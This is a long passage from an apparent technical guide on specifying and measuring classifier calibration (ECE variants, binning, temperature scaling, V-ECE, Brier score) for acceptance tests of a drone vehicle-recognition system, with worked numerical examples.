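A similar problem arises when medical researchers combine images from several hospitals. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes calibration separately for each held-out set of images, because the proportion of cancers differs between sets and pooling them would let overestimates in one offset underestimates in another. It then averages the results, which can still hide poor calibration at one hospital.

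### Averaging over classes hides the launcher again

An office that learns about cancelling may turn to class-wise calibration error. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) recommended taking classes separately, and the measure has an established formula. For each class, the tester takes the score that the classifier gave to that class on every image, whether or not it was the answer, and sorts the images into bands by that score. In each band the tester compares the average score with the share of images that truly belong to the class. The gaps are weighted by the number of images, as in ECE, and the tester averages the totals over all K classes:

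Class-wise calibration error = (1 / K) Σ Σ (n / N) × |frequency − score|

The inner sum runs over the bands and the outer sum over the classes. In version 2, 100 images have a launcher score of 0.95 and 83 of them show a launcher, so the gap is 0.12. Weighting the gap by 100 out of 10,000 reduces it to 0.0012, and dividing by 20 classes reduces it to 0.00006, which is less than 1/800 of the 0.05 limit.

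The launcher's gap is diluted twice. First, it is averaged with the launcher scores on the other 9,900 images, most of which are correctly close to zero. Then the launcher's result is averaged with those of 19 other classes. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) describes the first effect. With many classes, the measure gives as much weight to low probabilities for very unlikely classes as to high ones for the correct class, and the result can be artificially low.

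Class-wise error also has a maximum, which falls as the number of classes grows. On any image the scores add up to 1 and one class is correct, so the differences between score and truth, added over all the classes, come to at most 2. Dividing by the number of classes gives a maximum of 0.10 for 20 classes and 0.05 for 40, so a classifier with 40 classes can't fail a limit of 0.05, however bad its scores are. Even with 20 classes, version 2 had no real chance of failing. If right and wrong answers within a band have similar scores, it gives the true class an average score of about 0.63, which caps its class-wise error at about 0.037.

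Results from Gupta and Ramdas show this dilution. They compared the same types of network on sets of photographs with 10 and with 100 classes. For the network described above, class-wise error fell from 0.0046 with 10 classes to 0.0022 with 100, but the error computed for each predicted class, weighted by how often the network predicted it, rose from 0.025 to 0.118. The other three networks showed the same pattern.

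Weighting the classes helps little. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) defines a per-class error in which the user sets the importance of each class. If the office gave the launcher half of the total weight, the 0.12 gap would add only 0.0006. Lane describes another variant that squares each class's error before averaging, so that the worst classes dominate. This doesn't help either, because the result can never exceed the error of the worst class, and the launcher's gap contributes only 0.0012 to its own class's total. The office has to remove the first stage of averaging by judging the launcher answers at 0.95 and above on their own.

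### Three limits that look at the gap itself

The office could set a limit on the largest gap in any band, on the gap in the band above the decision threshold, or on the gap for each class within that band. With a limit of 0.05 in every case, the two versions fare as follows:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.016, pass | 0.010, pass |
| Class-wise calibration error | below 0.04, pass | below 0.04, pass |
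| Largest gap in any band | 0.17, fail | 0.01, pass |
| Gap at 0.95 and above | 0.17, fail | 0.00, pass |
| Largest gap for any class at 0.95 and above | at least 0.17, fail | 0.12, fail |

The last entry for version 1 follows without further data, because if the band is 0.17 overconfident overall, at least one class in it must be overconfident by at least 0.17.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any band. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* suggests it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. Version 1 would fail a limit on this error, and the limit would stay relevant if the unit changed its decision threshold.

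A limit on the largest gap in any band is also the most exposed to chance. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training better-calibrated classifiers, leaves out this measure because bands with few answers can dominate it. Suppose a band holds five answers with an average confidence of 0.50. The accuracy can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the smallest possible gap is 0.10, and the classifier fails a limit of 0.05 however many of the five it gets right. In Gupta and Ramdas's ten-class test, one network had an average error of 0.023 when they took each predicted class separately, but a largest gap of 0.771. Some of that gap may be real and some may come from a handful of answers in a nearly empty band, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell how much.

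One repair is to ignore bands with fewer than some minimum number of answers, with the minimum depending on the size of the test. But the top band may be one of the sparse ones, and the limit would then not apply to the answers the crew acts on. Another option is to average the bands with equal weight, as a measure in Lane's review does for all bands above a minimum size. Version 1 would then score 0.037 and pass. Any average over six bands, five of them good, dilutes the error in the bad one.

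The limit also applies regardless of how the crew uses the scores. It would reject a classifier for a gap of 0.06 at scores around 0.55, which may matter little if the crew treats everything below 0.60 as unknown. Lane's review uses the limit's usual abbreviation, MCE, for both maximum calibration error and the weighted per-class average, so a clause that uses "MCE" without a formula might let a contractor choose whichever is easier to meet.

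Version 2 fails only one limit in the table, the one on each class. That limit also takes the most testing, because each class needs its own supply of high-scoring answers. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out that the work of checking class-wise calibration grows in proportion to the number of classes. Version 2 has 20 classes but gave top-band answers for only two, so a limit at 0.95 and above would have nothing to test for the other 18.

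Small classes also look worse calibrated than they are. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) attributes this to folding, in which chance pushes a measured gap up or down, but taking the absolute value turns every deviation into error. The smaller the group, the larger the inflation. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated at 0.95 will show an average gap of about 0.010 on 300 answers, 0.017 on 100 and 0.035 on 25 by chance alone. If every class has the same limit, the rare vehicles, which may matter most, are the most likely to fail by chance.

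Adding limits also makes a good classifier more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of 20 limits, and the misses are independent, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one. The contractor would be right to object, and would probably price the risk into the bid.

The office can sensibly economise by setting limits only for the classes whose answers lead to action that is hard to undo. For this classifier, those might be tank and launcher. The office would then accept less certainty about "bus" answers, but buses would still count in the test, because a bus that the classifier calls a launcher is a wrong "launcher" answer. Limits on named classes won't find the unlabelled groups that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked for. Their method, or a similar one, could help testers search prototype results for such groups, and the office could write any they found into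 the acceptance test. The method itself would make a poor acceptance test, because the contractor could not know in advance which groups the software would pick out.

A limit on calibration error in the band above the decision threshold is the easiest to explain. The tester counts the correct answers among those scored 0.95 or above and compares the count with the number expected from the scores. Results below the threshold can't dilute this comparison, and the parties don't have to agree on how to divide the rest of the scale into bands, a choice that can change an ECE figure.

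*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a related formal method, selective calibration, which measures calibration error only on the answers that a system accepts. A second model decides which answers to accept by looking for inputs on which the score itself may be unreliable. The drone example uses a fixed threshold instead.

They also require the system to accept some minimum share of inputs, for example 80%, because otherwise it could look well calibrated by accepting almost nothing. A contract would need this condition too. Honest recalibration of version 1 would lower the scores of the 400 top answers from about 0.97 to 0.80. The classifier would then be calibrated on those answers, but it would have none left at 0.95 or above. A limit on that band would have nothing to measure, and the crew would never see a score high enough to let them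 act. A contractor could also empty the band on purpose by capping every score at 0.94. Requiring a minimum share of, say, 3% of test images to score at or above the threshold would make the office confront an empty band before delivery.

The office must also decide whether to limit both overconfidence and underconfidence. On a display that prompts a strike, a score that is too high is usually the more dangerous error. Calibration error has no sign, but *V-ECE* (2026) shows how to split it, for a two-class classifier, into overconfident and underconfident parts that sum to the total. For a single band, the tester only needs to keep the sign of the difference between the average score and the accuracy. A limit on overconfidence alone would accept version 2's tanks, even with a tolerance of 0.03, and still reject its launchers. But it would reward a contractor for lowering all the scores, which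 is another reason to require a minimum share.

The last drawback is that the calibration error for a threshold band is still an average, so a wide band can hide large errors in part of it. Suppose the unit's threshold were 0.90 instead of 0.95, and the office set its limit on all answers at 0.90 and above. Version 1 has 1,900 of them. Based on their scores, 1,783 should be right, but only 1,700 are, so the gap is 0.044 and the classifier passes. With the same payoffs as before, a crew acting on those answers would lose 100 units. The 1,500 well-calibrated answers between 0.90 and 0.95 hide most of the error in the 400 above them.

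So an office should set the limit at more than one score. It could require the tolerance to hold for all answers at 0.90 and above and again for all answers at 0.95 and above, with a minimum number of answers for each. Rossellini and colleagues search every range of scores, so that any user can pick a threshold later. But their measure doesn't divide by the number of answers in the range, so version 1 would score only 0.0164, the same as its ECE. For an acceptance test, two or three named thresholds, each judged only on the answers at or above it, would be stricter and easier to explain.

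### The case for one simple number

Supporters of an ECE limit can fairly reply that all this makes a contract harder to write, price and enforce. One number is easy to compare between bidders, and it gives a sound classifier one chance to fail through bad luck instead of several. ECE also uses every labelled image, which matters because labelled images of hostile vehicles are scarce. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025) says that ECE remains the most common measure because it is data-efficient and convenient to visualise.

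An ECE limit also catches broad overconfidence, a common fault. Classifier B from the earlier example has an ECE of 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.14, nearly three times the limit. The simple clause would often be enough if the worry is a contractor who never looked at the scores.

But the average needs less data because it counts answers the crew doesn't act on. For version 1, 96% of the evidence comes from below the decision threshold. Using it gives a steadier estimate than 400 answers would, but the estimate mostly measures calibration on scores the crew doesn't use. The limit can also reject a classifier that serves the crew well. If the lower bands were off by 0.06 and the top band were perfect, the ECE would be 0.058 and the classifier would fail. Whether that would be the right result depends on whether anyone uses the lower scores, for example to decide which images an analyst should look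 at first.

A low ECE also does not show that a classifier is accurate. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, lists this among ECE's flaws. If 30% of the test images show trucks, a program that ignores the image and always answers "truck, 0.30" has an ECE of zero. The same problem applies to calibration in general, though a threshold limit with a minimum share would at least reject this program, because none of its answers would reach 0.95. Whichever limit is used, an accuracy requirement has to accompany the calibration requirement.

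Simplicity is also a weaker argument for ECE than it first appears, because "When the screen shows 95% or more, at least 90% of the answers must be right" sets a single limit too, and a crew commander can understand it without learning what a confidence band is. ECE is still worth reporting with each delivery. It takes almost no work to compute once the scores are available, and a jump between versions would be a good reason to look more closely. If ECE had been the only acceptance test, both versions would have passed. A single limit on the answers at 0.95 and above would have stopped version 1, but stopping version 2 would have required a separate count for launchers.

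## Experiments on how calibration error is computed

An office that uses ECE, as an acceptance limit or as a figure to report with each delivery, has to specify how to compute it. The formula adds up gaps over confidence bands, which research papers and software call bins, but doesn't define where the bands begin and end. If the contract doesn't define this either, the contractor and the government can run correct programs on the same scores, answers and true classes and get results on opposite sides of the limit.

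### One file of answers, two verdicts

Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers and, to keep the arithmetic short, only five different scores occur.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| 0.82 | 200 | 172 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 0.88 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| 0.92 | 200 | 192 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 0.98 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | +0.08 |

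The contractor divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bands of equal width. The answers scored 0.82 and 0.88 share a band, and their errors partly cancel, leaving an average confidence of 0.85 against an accuracy of 0.83. The same happens to the answers scored 0.92 and 0.98. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.040, which meets a limit of 0.05.

The government's tester uses twenty bands of equal width, so each score has its own band, errors no longer cancel within a band, and the ECE is 0.072. A tester could also sort the answers by score and divide them into equal-count bands, each holding the same number of answers. Five bands of 200 also give 0.072, even though the contractor used more bands, because equal-count bands are narrow where the scores are crowded.

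The calibration error also depends on how the gaps are combined. Some researchers square each gap, take the weighted average and take the square root, so that large gaps count for more. On the contractor's own ten bands, this gives √(0.2 × 0.0144 + 0.8 × 0.0004) = 0.057.

| Method | Result | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bands, absolute gaps | 0.040 | pass |
| Twenty equal-width bands, absolute gaps | 0.072 | fail |
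| Five equal-count bands, absolute gaps | 0.072 | fail |
| Ten equal-width bands, squared gaps with the root | 0.057 | fail |
| Ten equal-width bands, squared gaps without the root | 0.003 | pass |

The last figure is on a different scale from the others, so comparing it with 0.05 is a mistake. A clause that specifies only "squared calibration error" makes this mistake easy.

Smaller details can also move answers between bands. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* puts a score that falls exactly on an edge into the lower band. The 400 top answers from version 2 of the drone classifier all had a score of exactly 0.95, so this rule would put them in the band below the one on which the crew acts. Rounding can also change an answer's band, if one party's file contains 0.9496 and the other's contains 0.95. The fifteen equal-width bands used in that paper have no edge at 0.95, so the top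 band, which starts at 0.933, would mix answers the crew acts on with answers it ignores.

### Too few bands hide errors and too many invent them

The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. The finer bands exposed errors that the wider ones cancelled, but they also hold fewer answers, so chance inflates their gaps, as it does for the rare vehicle classes.

A perfectly calibrated classifier with accuracy near p, tested on N answers in B equal-count bands, will have an ECE of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × B / N) by chance alone. If p is 0.8 and N is 1,000, this is 0.032 with ten bands, 0.045 with twenty and 0.064 with forty. Such a classifier would therefore usually fail a limit of 0.05 if the tester chose forty bands. Its ECE would also be higher on a small test than on a large one, so it is unfair to compare two bidders' ECE figures from test sets of different sizes.

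The two errors have been known for some time. Lane reports that Kumar and colleagues pointed out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that no finite number of bands can measure the true error, and that the measured error rises as the tester adds bands. Even with unlimited data, any banded figure understates the true error, because some errors always cancel out within the bands. Roelofs and colleagues found in 2022 that with limited data the figure can be too low or too high.

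Kumar and colleagues also showed that the ordinary squared estimate leads testers to reject well-calibrated models too often, and proposed subtracting the part due to chance. In the version Lane gives, the tester subtracts c(1 − c)/(n − 1) from each band's squared gap, where c is the band's average confidence and n its number of answers. For 25 answers at an average confidence of 0.80, the correction is 0.16/24 = 0.0067. A gap of 0.08 has a square of 0.0064, so the correction removes it entirely. A gap of 0.20 has a square of 0.04, of which 0.033 remains. The corrected total can be slightly negative, so a contract that uses it should specify that a negative result counts as zero.

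The true calibration error is never known for real data, so Roelofs and colleagues tested estimators on simulated data. They fitted smooth curves to the spread of real classifiers' scores and to the relation between score and accuracy, and treated those curves as the truth. They then generated artificial answers from the curves and compared each estimator's result with the known error. Equal-count bands were less biased than equal-width bands as the samples grew. According to Lane's summary, even the better estimators needed at least 500 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

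The estimator that had the least bias on realistic curves sets the number of bands automatically. It adds bands until adding another would make accuracy fall from one band to the next. This is sensible for most classifiers but would be a poor choice for a program where decoys are a concern. Version 1 of the drone classifier was right 92% of the time at scores between 0.90 and 0.95, but only 80% of the time above that. The method would widen the bands until that dip disappeared, as if it were noise.

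Lane reports that Kängsepp and colleagues chose the number of bands for a task with 5,000 answers by cross-validation, which uses each part of the data to check a choice made on the rest. The best number was 14. Most published work uses 10, 15 or 20 bands, which seems about right for tests of that size if an office only wants a reasonable number.

### Temperature scaling

Contractors will usually recalibrate before they deliver, and the most common method is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularized the method after finding that networks of its day were much more overconfident than older ones. The researchers compared a 5-layer network with a 1998 design to a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a public set of small photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one. In one training run, the error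 rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on the same images got worse. A contractor paid only for accuracy would have kept training despite the worsening loss.

The method works on the raw numbers that a network computes before the softmax function turns them into scores:

1. The engineer finishes training and freezes the network.
2. The engineer runs it on labelled images that it has not trained on and saves the raw numbers.
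3. A program divides all the raw numbers by one positive number T, the temperature, and applies softmax as usual.
4. It computes the cross-entropy loss of the resulting scores.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with other values of T and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
6. The delivered software divides by that T for every new image.

In the earlier softmax example, T = 2 would undo the doubling of the raw numbers and bring the score for "tank" back from 0.87 to 0.67. A T below 1 would raise the score. Dividing the raw numbers by a positive number never changes which class has the highest score, so the answers and accuracy stay the same. The contractor can therefore recalibrate without risking a missed accuracy requirement. The search for T takes less than a second.

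On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The researchers chose the temperature, T, on 5,000 images and measured the result on 10,000 others. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one network from 6.3% to 2.0% and of another from 5.5% to 1.9%. The ECE of a news classifier rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

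More complex methods often did worse. Matrix scaling adjusts each class's raw score using the scores of all the others, which for 100 classes means fitting about 10,000 parameters. With only 5,000 images to fit them on, it raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling has the opposite weakness, because it uses a single number that shifts all the scores in the same direction. Version 2 of the drone classifier was underconfident on tanks and overconfident on launchers, so any temperature that improved calibration on one would worsen it on the other.

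### The measure can pick the winner

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* tested whether the choice of measure changes which recalibration method looks best. One experiment used histogram binning, which replaces every score in a band with the accuracy observed there on held-out images. The researchers applied it once to all classes pooled and once to each class separately, and then computed the error both ways. On ImageNet the results were:

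| How the error was computed | No recalibration | Binning, classes pooled | Binning, each class separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, classes pooled | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE, each class separately | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Pooled binning removed more than three quarters of the error measured by ordinary ECE, while separate binning increased it. When the error was measured class by class, separate binning left the least error, and pooled binning removed less than a fifth. If one bidder used pooled binning and another used separate binning, both could truthfully claim to have the better-calibrated product.

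The same thing happens with temperature scaling if an engineer picks T to minimise a calibration measure instead of the cross-entropy loss. On ImageNet, temperatures chosen with equal-width measures gave an average ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.048 for those chosen with equal-count measures. ECE here also uses equal-width bands, so it favoured temperatures chosen with similar measures. A contractor who knows the acceptance formula can tune to it, but that effort is wasted unless the formula captures what the crew needs.

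The researchers also trained ten networks of the same design on each of three image sets and ranked them under many calibration measures. The measures agreed less than the researchers expected about which networks were best calibrated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, average agreement was between 0.43 and 0.62 on the first set and never above 0.35 on the other two. Networks of the same design probably differ little in calibration, so part of this disagreement must be noise. Competing products would be easier to tell apart.

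The paper recommends equal-count bands and squared gaps. With equal-count bands, the ranking of recalibration methods stayed much more stable as the number of bands varied from 10 to 50. The evidence for squared gaps is weaker, because measures that used them agreed with one another better than measures with absolute gaps on two of the image sets but worse on the third.

The paper had no reason to consider one drawback of using equal-count bands in a contract. The band edges depend on the data, so they change with every test and may not fall on the decision threshold. An office could get most of the benefit by dividing prototype results into equal-count bands, rounding the edges, moving one edge to the threshold, and writing the edges into the contract.

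### An estimate without bands

*V-ECE* avoids the choice of bands by measuring how much recalibration can improve a classifier's scores. The reasoning is that calibrated scores could not be improved this way, so the size of the possible improvement measures the calibration error.

The tester randomly divides the test answers into five parts. A program fits a recalibration function to four parts and applies it to the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. To estimate the ordinary absolute calibration error, the tester uses only the direction of each correction. If the function lowers an answer's score, the answer contributes its original score minus its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the function raises the score, the answer contributes its outcome minus its original score. The estimate is the average of these contributions over all answers.

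In the small example, 180 of the 200 answers scored 0.98 were right. If the function correctly lowers the score, each right answer contributes −0.02 and each wrong one 0.98. The total is 19.6 − 3.6 = 16, or 0.08 per answer, which equals the gap between the score and the accuracy of 0.90. If the function wrongly raises the score, the same answers contribute −0.08 each on average, which lowers the estimate. Ordinary ECE takes the direction of each gap from the same answers it uses to measure the gap, so even gaps caused by chance increase the estimate.

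This guarantees that the estimate, averaged over repeated tests, can't exceed the true error, though a single test can still come out too high by chance. The researchers also prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so the parties to a contract have to decide which kind of bias to accept.

To test the estimator, the researchers used the outputs of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers trained on tabular data, with test sets of about 900 to 10,000 items. As Roelofs and colleagues had done, they fitted the relation between score and outcome to real results, treated the fitted relation as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. They compared 17 estimators on the two-class problems and 5 on the multiclass problems.

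V-ECE was clearly the most accurate estimator for multiclass problems. For two-class problems with absolute gaps, a simpler variant of the same method was slightly more accurate, and V-ECE itself was statistically tied with ordinary ECE computed on 15 equal-count bands. Checking only whether the top answer is right is a two-class problem, so an office that does this would probably lose little accuracy by staying with ordinary ECE on equal-count bands. Ordinary ECE on 15 equal-width bands was significantly less accurate.

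The estimators differed more in whether they overestimated or underestimated the error. For absolute gaps on two-class problems, most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true error. For multiclass problems it was about 72%, and with squared errors it fell to between 30% and 37%.

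V-ECE typically underestimates the true error, which protects the contractor in an acceptance test. A result above the limit is fairly strong evidence that the classifier fails, but a result just below the limit is weak evidence that it passes. At the typical ratio, a true error of 0.058 would be measured as 0.049 and meet a limit of 0.05. An office that wanted to use V-ECE could set a stricter limit to compensate, but the right adjustment is uncertain because the benchmark contained no images and many of its two-class classifiers were already well calibrated. V-ECE also averages over all answers, so 400 bad answers in 10,000 would barely change it.

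The British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the first stage of Lane's 2025 review, which doesn't cover V-ECE. Lane concludes that no single measure is better than all the others, but recommends the corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated. Lane also warns that measures with a random component may be undesirable where an assurance process has to be repeatable. This applies to V-ECE because its division into five parts is random, though fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable.

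Lane also sees an advantage for regulatory compliance in cumulative measures, which have no settings to dispute, so both parties would get the same number every time. The tester sorts the answers by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus score, divides it by the number of answers and reports its largest distance from zero. In the small example, the divided total at the end of each score group is −0.024, −0.016, −0.032, −0.024 and −0.040, so the result is 0.040. The classifier still passes because the overconfident and underconfident groups partly cancel.

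### Passing without useful confidence

A contractor can meet the requirement in a way that defeats its purpose, and better estimators don't prevent this. The simplest way is similar to the program that always answered "truck, 0.30". If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the contractor can discard its scores and display 0.90 for every answer, which makes the ECE zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that grade the reasoning steps of language models, points out that measures based on bands reward collapsing the scores in this way.

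With the earlier payoffs of 1 and 9 units, a crew that acted on 10,000 such answers would gain 9,000 units and lose 9,000. Suppose instead that the classifier gives half its answers a score of 0.98 and half a score of 0.82, and both scores are accurate. Its overall accuracy is still 90% and its ECE is still zero, but a crew that acts only on the higher scores gains 4,900 − 100 × 9 = 4,000 units. V-ECE and the cumulative measure don't distinguish the two classifiers either, since both are calibrated. At a decision threshold of 0.95, the minimum share already needed to guard against capped scores would also reject the classifier with the constant score.

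The other way is to recalibrate on the acceptance data, as a contractor might do in good faith with a shared test set. Suppose a contractor applies histogram binning to the small example, replacing 0.62 with 0.50, 0.82 with 0.86 and so on. Every score on those 1,000 answers now equals the observed accuracy in its band, so the ECE is exactly zero, however the classifier would perform on new images. Recalibrating this way can even make a good classifier worse. If a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores near 0.8 is recalibrated using twenty bands of 50 answers, its new scores will be off by about 0.045 on average because they copy the chance results of one test, but the ECE on that test will be zero.

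Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, studied nine sets of credit records, using 60% of each for training, 20% for recalibration and 20% only for measurement. Recalibration helped badly calibrated models but could raise the ECE of models that were already well calibrated, especially when a flexible method had few records to learn from. The smallest set had about 1,000 records, which left about 200 for recalibration. If Cavus had measured the ECE on the recalibration records, these increases in error would probably have looked like improvements.

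Temperature scaling leaks less than histogram binning because it fits only one number, and on thousands of acceptance images the effect would be small. But the tester can't tell from the scores alone how many numbers the contractor fitted, or how many values of T and versions of the model it tried before choosing the one that did best on those images. A rule that bars all use of the acceptance data is much easier to check. V-ECE fits a recalibration function to the test answers, but it doesn't break this rule because the tester discards the function afterwards and the delivered scores don't change.

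The office should divide the data into recalibration and acceptance sets by flight or by collection site, never frame by frame. A drone filming one parked tank for a minute produces hundreds of almost identical frames. If half go into each set, the contractor has in effect recalibrated on the acceptance data, although the files are separate. Even with a clean split, the test only shows that the scores are calibrated under the conditions in which the images were collected.

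### What the clause has to fix

A clause that limits calibration error needs to state the full formula, including whether the gaps are absolute or squared, whether there is a square root, and whether the tester corrects for chance. It also needs to list the numerical edges of the score bands, with one edge at each decision threshold, give a rule for scores that fall exactly on an edge, and specify the number of decimal places in the recorded scores.

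Even with a written definition, two programs may compute different values, so the contract should include the program itself, with its version and any random seed, and state that its result is the one that counts. Before the test, both parties could also check their software on a small file with a known answer, such as the five-score example above. A party that got 0.040 where the contract's bands give 0.072 would then find the disagreement before it could affect the test result.

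The contract should require the contractor to list every image used for training or recalibration, and to deliver the temperature or other correction as a frozen part of the model. The government should test on its own independent set and release only the result. If the classifier fails and the contractor adjusts it, the second test needs new images, because a contractor who gets repeated results from the same set can tune to it without seeing the images. The office has to budget for the new images before the first test, since it will have little bargaining power to ask for them after a failure.

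## The Brier score: from weather forecasts to target classifiers

Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy over a group of answers, so the contract has to define the groups, and a classifier that gives every answer the same score can still pass. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It is calculated answer by answer, so it needs no confidence bands, and it penalises uninformative scores as well as wrong ones. However, it usually depends far more on accuracy than on calibration, which is a weakness in an acceptance limit.

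### A score that gives forecasters no reason to bluff

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. He thought a bad grading system changes the forecasts themselves. If a bureau grades its forecasters by how often they call "rain" or "no rain" correctly, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% will say "no rain" every time, and the public never hears about the 30%.

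Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed that forecasters state a probability for each outcome. Each forecast's score would be the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and the result, coded as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The forecaster's score would be the average across forecasts, with 0 being perfect. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier warned that a forecaster who stated only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would be "fooling nobody but himself".

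Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2 because it counts both rain and no rain. The modern version for two outcomes counts only one of them:

Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over all N forecasts. For a target classifier, c can be the confidence score and the event can be that the classifier's answer is right. Fisch and colleagues use this version when there are more than two classes, and it suits a crew that sees one class and one score.

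Other versions use the scores for all the classes, and Lane notes that modern usage divides the total by the number of classes. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a tank 0.7 for "tank", 0.2 for "truck" and 0.1 for "bus". Scoring only the top answer gives 0.09, Brier's original sum gives 0.14, and dividing that sum by three gives 0.047. A contract that says only "Brier score" could mean any of these. With 20 classes, a program that ignored the image and gave every class 0.05 would score 0.0475 on the divided version and meet a limit of 0.05.

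The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that sets a penalty for a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if anything else gives them a higher one. If an answer has probability p of being right and its score is c, the average Brier penalty is:

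p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part does not depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 at a score of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.9 and 0.30 at 1. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a contractor gains nothing on average by raising or lowering its scores from the true probabilities.

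Some formulas that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the contract used the absolute difference between score and outcome, the same answer would average 0.42 at a score of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a score of 1. A contractor paid on that formula would do best to raise every score above 0.5 to 1.

### The record of rain forecasts

Weather forecasting shows that people can meet a calibration standard in routine work. According to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler described results from operational and experimental US programs and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

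The calibration record is weaker at the ends of the scale. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts at 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were well calibrated, but those below 0.3 and above 0.9 were not. The channel also overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. This matters to an office with a decision threshold of 0.95, because good calibration in the middle of the scale is little evidence of good calibration at the top.

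### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives them as follows:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (n / N) × (f − c)²

Resolution = Σ (n / N) × (f − b)²

Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The sums run over the distinct scores. For each score c, n is the number of answers with that score and f is the share of them that are right. The share of all answers that are right is b.

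Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how well the scores separate answers that are likely to be right from answers that are not. A high value is good, and a constant score has a resolution of zero. Uncertainty is the Brier score a forecaster would get by stating b every time. In weather forecasting it reflects the climate, which no forecaster controls. But when the event is "the answer is right", uncertainty depends on the classifier's accuracy.

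Classifiers A and B, which gave identical answers but different scores, show how the terms work:

| Classifier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.160 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.160 | 0.161 |

A classifier that gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.80 on each would get a Brier score of 0.160. B's score is slightly worse because its overconfidence adds slightly more to the score than its ability to rank its answers takes away.

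*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score and shows that better-informed forecasts have better resolution. The distinction affects how much a repair costs. Zhu and Ebert, who worked at weather centres in the United States and Australia, point out that forecasters can always correct reliability statistically afterwards, but not resolution. Recalibrating B to match A would take an afternoon, while a contractor whose classifier has poor resolution needs a better one.

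### What "at most 0.05" accepts and rejects

Suppose we test three classifiers against a specification that includes the requirement "The Brier score shall not exceed 0.05". Each classifier gives all its answers the same confidence score.

| Classifier | Answers that are right | Score on every answer | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, clear imagery | 95% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | pass |
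| Overconfident, clear imagery | 95% | 0.999 | 0.0499 | pass |
| Calibrated, hard imagery | 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 | fail |

The overconfident classifier's confidence scores imply one error in 1,000 answers, but it makes 50. The reliability term adds only 0.0024 to its Brier score, and the uncertainty term adds the other 0.0475. Even if the classifier reported a confidence of 1.00 on every answer, its Brier score would be exactly 0.05 and it would pass.

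The classifier on hard imagery fails to meet the limit even though its scores are calibrated. A crew using it knows that one answer in five is wrong and can take a second look before acting. A calibrated classifier that gives every answer the same score needs an accuracy of about 94.7% to meet the limit, so the clause is in effect an accuracy requirement.

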